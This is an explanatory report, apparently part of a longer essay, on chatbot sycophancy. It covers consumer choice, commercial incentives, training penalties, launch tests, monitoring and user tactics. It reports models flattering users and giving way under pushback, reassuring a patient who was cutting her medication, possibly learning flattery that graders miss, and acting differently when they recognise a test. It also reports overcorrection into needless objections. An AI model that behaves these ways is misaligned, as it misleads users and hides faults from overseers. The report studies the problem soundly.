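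The 0.1% figure is not strong evidence that hardly anybody wants an agreeable model. After August 2025 only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to pick it over the default, so most ChatGPT users couldn't have added to the figure however much they liked the model. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had claimed the previous spring would be half a million people.

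### The case for leaving it to the customer

The #Keep4o protesters make a strong consumer-choice argument. One post in Lai's study compares OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes the plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Adults may read horoscopes, hire life coaches who never criticise them and ask only their kindest friend for advice. Some people get little warmth anywhere else. A company that withholds warmth from them for their own good is paternalistic, because it overrides their judgement about their own lives. OpenAI itself now speaks of "treating adults like adults".

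Much of this argument is right about warmth, but warmth isn't sycophancy. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in two styles, one warm and informal and the other machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how people judged the dispute, how they rated the reply or whether they would return. People responded instead to being told they were right. A company can therefore stop its AI from endorsing whatever the user says and still keep the warmth that the argument defends.

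Doing this in training may be harder. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), by three members of Ibrahim's team, compared models before and after training for warmth. Both versions answered the same questions, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Training for warmth could make the models more sycophantic, so a developer that wants only warmth has to check that it hasn't also trained the model to agree with users.

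If some people do want agreement, it matters whether they want it only in the moment or would still want it after thinking it over. Dana wanted encouragement on the evening she pasted in the café's accounts. If someone had asked her a month earlier whether she would like a money coach that praised any accounts she showed it, she would surely have said no. A company that respects her choices has to decide whether to follow what she wanted that evening or what she would have said a month earlier.

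People's survey answers about AI differ from how they respond when they use it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. In their own study, about 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini or got its comments on an email they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version stayed right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

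Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar gap. In one experiment, people said they valued emotional support much more from friends and family than from an AI. In another, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

A defender of consumer choice can reasonably reply that people routinely claim higher tastes than they have when their answers have no consequences. Those who picked the flattering chatbot also seemed candid about their reasons. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known that they were choosing comfort, which isn't irrational. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose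 a style won't be enough, since so many choose flattery. But someone who thinks the choice belongs to the user will say that letting users choose worked as it should.

The argument that users chose this behaviour is much weaker when they don't know what they are getting. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who picks a chatbot for comfort and gets it has made a choice, but a company can't claim consent from someone who wanted a neutral opinion and unknowingly got their own opinion back.

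Sycophancy can affect anyone, not only gullible people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it influenced people regardless of their age, personality or attitude to AI, even when they knew that an AI had written the reply. "Everyone is susceptible," co-author Pranav Khadpe told The New York Times, adding that it might be hard even to notice. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of an ideally rational user who revises each belief exactly as the evidence requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still lead this user into false certainty by confirming each bolder version of a hunch. Real people do not reason this well, but the model makes it harder to argue that better reasoning alone would protect them.

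A direct test would be to tell people what a flattering chatbot does to their judgement and then let them choose again. Ibrahim and colleagues leave this test to future work. If most people still chose flattery, the charge of paternalism would be much stronger.

The user's choice would still not justify all of the harm, because some of it falls on other people. The argument for letting adults make their own mistakes applies when they bear the consequences themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the missing apology was owed to someone else, who had never opened the chatbot and had no say in its tone. Dana's case fits the argument better because the savings were hers, but the conversation also made her brother look jealous without any evidence.

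### Does flattery keep customers?

Users' preferences also give companies a motive to keep chatbots flattering, since a developer that trains the flattery out may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues call the incentives perverse because the feature that causes the harm also drives engagement, and they conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

A small effect on retention would be enough to create the incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.10 = 10 months and pays $200. If flattery cuts cancellations to 8%, the average stay is 1/0.08 = 12.5 months and the company collects $250. That drop of two percentage points, too small to show up in experiments of this size, raises revenue per subscriber by a quarter. But if flattery puts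 people off and cancellations rise to 12%, the company collects only about $167. Revenue therefore depends heavily on which way the effect goes, and the companies are the ones with the data.

Public evidence suggests that flattery keeps people using chatbots, but the evidence is weak. The 13% increase that Cheng and colleagues found was in people's stated intention to return after a single conversation or reply. OpenAI has not published the figures behind its employees' claim that the April update brought users back more often. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions among chatbot users, reports a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and people deep in a delusion may both prompt more endorsement and have more to say. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the share of users who chose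 the model each day, but not how many subscribers had cancelled when it was first removed.

The incentive to make chatbots more flattering may also be weaker than the argument assumes. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and either sycophantic version. If this holds for real customers, a company gains nothing by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is, but it does lose something by making it more accurate. The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

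Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid flattering users. Flattery can embarrass a company, as it did OpenAI in April 2025, and no law required the rollback that followed. Three months later, OpenAI replaced a model that many people loved with one they found colder, which a business wouldn't do if it cared only about keeping them attached. The models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested also differed so widely that competition has plainly not forced every developer to flatter.

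Business customers ought to push in the same direction. A firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money when the model agrees with an employee who has misread a clause, and it can test several models on old contracts before it buys one. This gives developers a reason to make models accurate, but only if buyers can see the mistakes and lose money from them. Dana's employer paid for her coaching app, never read its replies and lost nothing when the café closed. Some professional users, such as the creative business owner who missed GPT-4o, also don't want a stricter model.

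The August 2025 episode shows both pressures at work within a few days. OpenAI was willing to give up GPT-4o, but reversed the decision when paying customers protested. It retired the model six months later, after giving its successors some of the warmth those customers had asked for. Testing would be needed to show whether the successors also gained some of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Competition discourages a fault only when customers can recognise it. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. Users often discover factual sycophancy eventually. Dana knew by spring that the accounts had been bad, so the developer may lose her as a customer, though too late to help her. But users may never discover social sycophancy. The man who concluded that his girlfriend's anger was a red flag has no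 reason to try a rival chatbot, because as far as he knows this one gave him good advice.

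## What can developers do, and how well has it worked?

A rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025 can only restore an earlier model with its existing faults. To make a model less sycophantic than its predecessors, a developer has to train it differently and needs tests that can show whether the training worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their progress, nearly all from tests they ran on their own models.

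### Making flattery costly in training

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI adds that changing a system prompt is easier than training but has less effect on the answers.

The earlier invented example shows how this works. With half the weight on user approval, the flattering answer earned 0.75 and the candid one 0.65. Suppose the developer now grades each answer for sycophancy as well, giving the flattering answer 0.8 and the candid one 0.1, and subtracts *p* times that grade from the reward:

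- candid answer: 0.65 − 0.1*p*
- flattering answer: 0.75 − 0.8*p*

The candid answer scores higher when 0.7*p* exceeds 0.1, or when *p* is above about 0.14. The developer can keep using clicks from users who like flattery, because the penalty then outweighs them.

The result then depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. If it detects only gushing praise, training may teach the model to flatter in ways the grader misses. Georgetown Law reports that experts worry about this. More skilful flattery would be harder to detect than the obvious flattery in the April update.

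Developers can also improve the preference data by letting raters check facts, which Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not do, or by hiring raters who know the subject. Either change should make raters less likely to reward agreement out of ignorance, but it won't help where they know that an answer is flattering and like it anyway.

Anthropic has tried training its models to disagree with users when disagreement is justified. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how it did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers studied how people push back on advice they dislike, for instance by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to build artificial conversations about relationships. The model in training wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude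 graded how well they followed Anthropic's rules for Claude's behaviour.

This training is meant to stop a model from dropping sound advice because the user objects. Dana never objected, since the chatbot agreed with her at once. The training would help someone like her only if the model also learned to be franker in its first reply.

### Written rules

Without a written standard, raters and graders judge by their own taste. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how their models should behave. The Model Spec, which Georgetown Law quotes at length, has separate rules for factual and subjective questions. On factual questions, the content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge why somebody holds a view, but it should not change its position solely to agree. When people ask for criticism of their ideas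 or work, it should behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

The factual rule is easy to test, because anyone can ask a question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. Under this rule, Dana's chatbot should have read the accounts the same way whether or not she thought they were healthy. The Model Spec gives less guidance about her brother. It says the model should state its assumptions and give a thoughtful rationale, but two reasonable people could follow that advice and write quite different replies.

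OpenAI's Model Spec wasn't enough to prevent the April 2025 update, although the company says it considers agreement with the Spec when choosing reward signals. OpenAI later conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests. Anthropic has a copy of Claude apply its constitution during training, so the rules directly affect the model. But that copy may misread the rules in the same way as the model it is grading.

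### Tests that can stop a launch

Before the April update, OpenAI could block a launch based on its safety tests, but these mostly dealt with malicious users. It also tested for faults such as deception, though more to track progress than to block a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

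A test that determines whether a model is released needs a pass mark, preferably one the company sets before it sees the results. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide on releases, and had not arranged independent checks of its fixes.

Choosing the pass mark is also hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports how often the model gave in when a user insisted on something it knew to be wrong. Opus 5 did so more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than Anthropic's other recent models. A rule that every new model must match the best one so far would have stopped the launch, while a rule that Opus 5 must improve on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, would have allowed it.

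Anthropic tests for sycophancy partly through an automated audit. One model probes the new model in simulated situations, running about 3,200 sessions based on roughly 1,600 scenarios, most of them handwritten. A separate model scores the new model's behaviour on several dozen qualities. Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic has made public, works in much the same way.

Because the investigator can keep talking, an audit like this can examine long conversations, which tests with a single question don't cover. If a model gives way to 3% of challenges, a test with one challenge per conversation will show a 3% failure rate. But if each challenge has the same chance of success, a user who makes ten of them has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, chance of getting the model to give way at least once. The model may then keep giving way, because Claude, according to Anthropic, tries to stay consistent with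 what it has already said in a conversation.

In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had severe epilepsy, allege a gradual failure of this kind. They claim ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her as she reduced her medication and described worrying symptoms, according to Business Standard. She died in February 2026. OpenAI says the case involves an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Long test conversations with simulated patients could check that claim. Business Standard argues that developers should test how their systems behave with vulnerable users over time.

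### Monitoring and product features

Some failures become visible only after launch. In March and April 2026, Anthropic sampled a million conversations on claude.ai, its chat service, and used an automated tool to pick out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, a topic test designers might not have thought to examine. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

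Anthropic singles out pushback from users as a cause. Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Across all conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without.

These figures explain little of the problem in conversations about relationships. If the same two rates applied there, the overall rate would be 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%, or about 11%, far below 25%. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations, or most of the excess has another cause. One likely cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only the user's side of the story. If so, a model trained to withstand pushback could still side too readily with the user.

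Monitoring also has limits. The grader was a version of Claude and may have misjudged some conversations, although staff checked a small number by hand. The transcripts don't show what people did next. The study also covered only claude.ai, so it would have missed a conversation in an app like Dana's, even if the app ran on Claude.

Other measures change the product around the model, such as reminders to take a break during long sessions. These might help someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for hours, but they don't change the answers, and in Dana's case one bad answer was enough to cause harm.

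Developers can also offer personality settings, since no single manner suits hundreds of millions of people. Georgetown Law records that OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities after the rollback. This is harmless if the setting changes only the tone, but if a warmer setting also makes the model more likely to agree with users, people who ask for kindness will get flattery they didn't choose.

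### What the companies report

OpenAI published its first sycophancy figures with GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored replies to a fixed set of messages that might prompt sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and a version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the main version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

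These are large falls, and the A/B results are more convincing because real people wrote the messages. But OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the reward in training and the scores in the tests. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that grader overlooks. Anthropic says that, unless it states otherwise, the alignment tests for Opus 5 don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training.

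In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to improve how it responds to people in distress, a problem related to sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It built its new tests from difficult cases, so their failure rates do not represent ordinary conversations.

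Anthropic similarly says its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in tests with Petri. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check, rates the claim as confirmed, but it relies on the company's own announcement, so it confirms only that Anthropic made the claim.

Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic also measured Opus 4.7 as less sycophantic than the company's earlier models and its rivals, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic tested the Google model on the same scale as the others, but it is Google's competitor and chose the scale itself.

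Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 a harder test in its study of personal guidance. It used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 received part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and had to continue from there, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

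Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

This is good evidence that the newer model recovers better from a bad start, but weaker evidence that training on disagreement was the reason. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

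Progress since then has been uneven. Opus 5 gave in to users more often than Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. OpenAI has meanwhile explained more about its testing. In the card for its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, it says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. This is sensible because GPT-5 was less sycophantic when it reasoned first.

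Developers also can't assume that a model behaves the same way outside tests, because it may recognise a test and act differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns alignment tests in general, but it applies to sycophancy too.

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic have reported less favourable results for recent models. In Naveed and Fain's test, GPT-5.4-mini often gave in when a user persisted. In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, memory notes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more likely to adopt a user's mistaken moral views.

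Both results are consistent with the claim that newer models flatter less than older ones, but they suggest that a model with a low rate in a developer's test may flatter more when a user persists or when it runs in a deployer's software. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself, with some outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and others, and its alignment tests mainly covered the model rather than products such as the Claude app.

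### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Developers who want a model to be both friendly and frank may find that training for one undermines the other. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and four smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from donated conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts, and then trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

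The original and warm models answered the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models had higher error rates on all four, ranging from 4.9 percentage points higher on general knowledge to 8.6 higher on medicine. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a wrong belief or an expression of sadness. In their example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

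| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but these averages reach only the bottom of that range, and only when the message contains sadness or a wrong belief.

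The table also shows that most of the extra errors come from a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy, so a test for sycophancy alone would miss them. The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion to agree with. Only the further 4 points or so that appeared when the user expressed a wrong belief can count as sycophancy.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. When they trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

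When the researchers simply instructed three of the models to be warm, they saw similar but smaller and less consistent losses. When the message contained a wrong belief, one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points. A personality setting that works by adding an instruction could have the same effect, so a company should test each personality, not just the default.

These results don't show that warmth and truth must conflict. The researchers used a simple training method and note that large developers may have more sophisticated ones. They suggest two possible causes of the conflict. A model trained on human writing may learn to soften the truth to be kind, as people often do, and raters may reward warmth over correctness. The researchers propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Whether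 either approach would preserve both qualities is still unknown.

Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to how people judged a dispute. This is somewhat encouraging, because it means users don't need a cold chatbot to take criticism seriously. For now, though, the burden of proof is on any company that makes its chatbot friendlier and says nothing else has changed.

### When the correction goes too far

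Training against sycophancy can make a model more likely to contradict users whether or not they are right. A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on a test in which every user was mistaken.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that a user is right. An answer that agrees earns 0.9, and one that raises a needless objection earns 0.6. The grader wrongly gives the agreement 0.8 for sycophancy and gives the objection 0. With the penalty, agreement earns 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which is less than 0.6 when *p* is above 0.375. So a penalty between 0.14 and 0.375 stops the flattery, but a heavier one trains the model to object when users are right. A more accurate grader would widen the safe range.

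Real developers can't calculate these limits as neatly, so they need tests that include users who are right. The simplest way is to write two versions of each case. Dana's chatbot could get one set of accounts that shows a loss and another that shows a healthy profit, each with the same hopeful comment. A good model would warn her about the first and congratulate her on the second.

The wording of a test matters too. In Anthropic's study of guidance, the grader checked whether the model was willing to push back and to maintain its position when challenged. A stubborn model could score well on both while ignoring a user's good point. The test of Opus 5 under pressure avoids this problem because it uses cases where the model knows the user is wrong.

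Anthropic has begun to measure overcorrection directly. In June 2026, it reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, and the model's system card also covers what the company calls "wet blanket" responses. A month later, the company's audit of Opus 5 showed a slightly more condescending tone. People inside the company who tried the model had made the same complaint, especially about early versions.

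Users' ratings are a poor guide to a model's tone. People often feel less respected when someone corrects them, as Naveed and Fain's participants seem to have, so a developer can't tell from a low rating alone whether the model was rude or just corrected a mistake. To find out, the developer has to compare two replies that make the same correction in different tones.

### How much of this can a developer fix?

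Developers have more control over sycophancy than anyone else. By its own measurements, OpenAI greatly reduced it between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and users didn't have to learn anything or change a setting. At least one model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests almost never agreed inappropriately, so developers whose models often do can hardly say they can't prevent it.

Developers also know the most about their models. They can compare two versions of a model on live conversations, inspect the training data and see which complaints are increasing, while outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. A company that knows where its model fails and can correct it has a stronger duty to do so than someone who would first have to discover the problem.

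Critics of this view reply that developers can't fully foresee how the models they sell will be used. The maker of a companion app may add another firm's memory notes, or train the model to be warmer, after the developer has finished testing it. The *Nature* study predicts that many companies will use simple methods like its own, and warns that safety testing still focuses on models before release and pays too little attention to such later changes.

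There is also no agreed standard for judging some answers. Anthropic found its highest rate of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality, but its grading criteria favoured frankness and pushback. A religious user who asks how to interpret an answered prayer may find a challenge to the premise disrespectful, while an atheist may consider any other response flattery. Li and colleagues argue that better detectors can't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide where legitimate support ends. Developers have no special authority to decide that for everyone, but every model they release reflects some decision about it.

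This reply is convincing about disputed values but much less so about deployers. A developer can't test every app, but it knows that companies will tell its model to be upbeat and give it notes about their customers, and it can test the model under those conditions before selling it. Such tests could have shown whether the model would still detect nine months of losses in a set of accounts. In the case of Dana's brother, the developer would have had to decide how much a chatbot should rely on one person's account of another.

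## How far can users protect themselves?

Dana couldn't retrain the model or rewrite the coaching app's system prompt, but she could have worded her message differently, shown the accounts to somebody else, or trusted the answer less. None of these steps takes much effort, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

### Asking instead of telling

The best-tested advice is to ask a question instead of stating a belief. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, used 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers turned each question into ten statements. Some asserted the claim or its opposite outright, while others began with words like "I believe", "I am convinced" or "The user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5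 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 questions and statements, and two of these models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. But the median reply scored only 1, so the flattery was usually mild. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, because excessive agreement was one of the five things the graders looked for, and a question with no opinion in it gives the model nothing to agree with. So a low score doesn't prove the advice was better.

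The researchers also tested three ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to messages that stated an opinion. Their statistical model implies that telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a more sycophantic score by about 46%. Telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering cut them by about 62%. Having a separate model do the rewording, so that the answering model saw only the question, cut them by about 81%. Users can do this rewording themselves by asking a question that leaves out their opinion.

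Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy rose as users sounded more certain, which might suggest that users can reduce it by sounding unsure. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) found nearly the opposite. He asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, allowing only yes or no answers. The models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, to "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time, and to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time.

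Some of that difference may come from the meaning of "maybe", since almost any name might be the better choice. But the tentative version also got more agreement, by 75% to 54%, when the user wrote "I should go with Luna" followed by "maybe?" or "right?", where that explanation fits less well. People who hedge because they want an honest opinion may therefore get more agreement than people who sound confident.

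Following a stated choice with a question isn't enough either. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points compared with the plain question, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. So Dana would have gained little by saying she was about to invest and then asking whether this was wise. She would have done better to paste in the accounts and ask whether the café had made money.

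Parikh's results show that tips about wording can go out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed slightly more often with "right?" than with the plain question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 percentage points less often. The results don't show which wording gets the best advice, because Parikh used low-stakes choices and couldn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

### Hiding which view is one's own

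Users can also describe an opinion without saying it is theirs, but just writing in the third person has a weak effect. When Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, the odds of a more sycophantic score fell by only about 21%. In the same test, telling the model not to be sycophantic cut those odds by about half. The small effect of the rewording isn't surprising, because "the user believes" still shows whose opinion it is.

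Presenting both sides without saying which is one's own may work better. Dana could have written that a brother and sister disagree about an investment, and given each one's reasons. Parikh's results offer some indirect support. Naming both options in the question reduced agreement from 48% to 31%, although some of the extra "no" answers were probably refusals to choose. The chatbot would still have had only Dana's account of what her brother thought.

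In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested how much cues in a user's message affect sycophancy in social situations. They gave nine freely downloadable models eight versions of each message, changing only a line that expressed, for example, confidence, distress or a wish for reassurance. Distress and requests for reassurance often made the models more sycophantic, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

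Each model's sensitivity score is the average difference between pairs of versions. If *k* of the eight versions draw a sycophantic reply, then *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 pairs differ. The score is highest, at 16/28 or about 0.57, when half the versions draw sycophantic replies, and it is zero when either none or all of them do. On open-ended requests for personal advice, several models came close to being sycophantic in every version, siding with the user in most of them. Careful wording can do little to prevent sycophancy in such a model. The models tested are fairly small and old, so the result may not hold for the leading chatbots.

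### Asking for the opposing case

Another common tip is to ask for arguments against a plan. An experiment on how people test their ideas suggests that this helps, but less than one might hope. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 adults play a guessing game with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. Over three rounds, they stated their guesses, rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100, and saw more sets of three numbers that fitted the rule.

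The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel surer, but has learned nothing, because both rules allow those numbers. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong. The researchers changed how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
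|---|---|---|
| From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions about which examples to choose, GPT-5.1 did about as badly at helping participants find the rule as the version designed to confirm their guesses. The choice of examples was enough to hinder them, without any praise or false statements. A fifth version, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

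Examples that contradicted people's guesses made them much less confident but didn't clearly help them find the rule, since the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could be due to chance. People did best with examples chosen without regard to what they thought. About 70% of them still failed to find the rule, but their confidence had usually fallen a lot, so they were at least less likely to be confidently wrong.

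The game was abstract, and participants had little at stake. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may have affected the comparison of confidence. But the result suggests that users should ask for information before they reveal their theory, and that asking the chatbot to argue against the theory is the next best option.

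Asking a chatbot for the opposing case has another weakness, because it can produce one against a good plan too. The existence of objections is therefore not evidence against the plan, and the user has to look at what they are. "Cafés often fail" applies to every café, but Dana could have checked an objection like "these accounts show a loss in nine months out of twelve" in a minute.

### Standing instructions, fresh conversations and second opinions

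All of these techniques depend on users remembering them, perhaps while excited about a plan. A standing instruction in a chatbot's settings avoids this problem. In Naveed and Fain's study, one such instruction raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini stayed correct under repeated pressure by about 22 percentage points. But people liked the stricter version less, so they may turn the instruction off. An app like Dana's might not let customers add instructions.

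Anthropic advises users to start a new conversation, which should stop a model from building on its own earlier flattery. This is sensible, but it may fail in a product that keeps notes about its users. In Bensal and colleagues' memory experiments, models adopted users' mistaken moral views far more often when they started a new conversation with stored notes than when they could read the whole earlier conversation. Users who want a fresh start should therefore also switch off memory, if the product allows it. How much a new conversation helps by itself is still unclear, because these experiments weren't designed to test that advice.

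A second source can supply facts the first left out, but it should be of a different kind. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested backed users far more often than people did, so a second chatbot may well repeat the first one's mistake. Dana's brother was a second source, but the chatbot gave her a reason to ignore him.

### How people notice sycophancy, and why some welcome it

These methods help only users who suspect a problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, published in January 2026, shows how some people come to suspect one. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. They read some of these closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was in the rest.

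Many users first noticed stock praise such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of a reply. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it by proposing bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, asked the same question with a different slant, or compared the reply with a book, a web search or another chatbot.

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts and instructions. One user stopped asking ChatGPT whether bananas might be causing a reaction and instead asked for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that it couldn't guess the answer they expected. Others gave it commands rather than descriptions of a character, or told it what to do rather than what to avoid. Some learned to skip the compliments, switched to a rival or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots. The researchers could not measure whether any of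 this worked.

Not everyone wanted less sycophancy. People dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health said ChatGPT's validation comforted them. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. The researchers conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and that chatbots should adapt to context.

These accounts deserve serious attention, but some of them aren't about sycophancy in the sense used here. One user, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it takes to seek support. A chatbot can say that to someone in distress without agreeing with anything false or unwise. It would be sycophantic if it also assured them that everyone who disagreed with them was an enemy.

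The sample can't show how ordinary users behave. Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more at ease with technology than most people, and the study mainly covers ChatGPT. People who never noticed flattery had no reason to post about it. The percentages are also rough. The search terms included general words such as "letter" and "attitude", and the researchers judged sentiment by counting emotional words, so a complaint that quoted ChatGPT's compliments might have been classed as positive.

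One user posted that they had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then lost all motivation and gave up after learning that the chatbot praised everything. But if a chatbot praises everything, its praise isn't evidence that a project is good or bad.

### How much is a chatbot's agreement worth?

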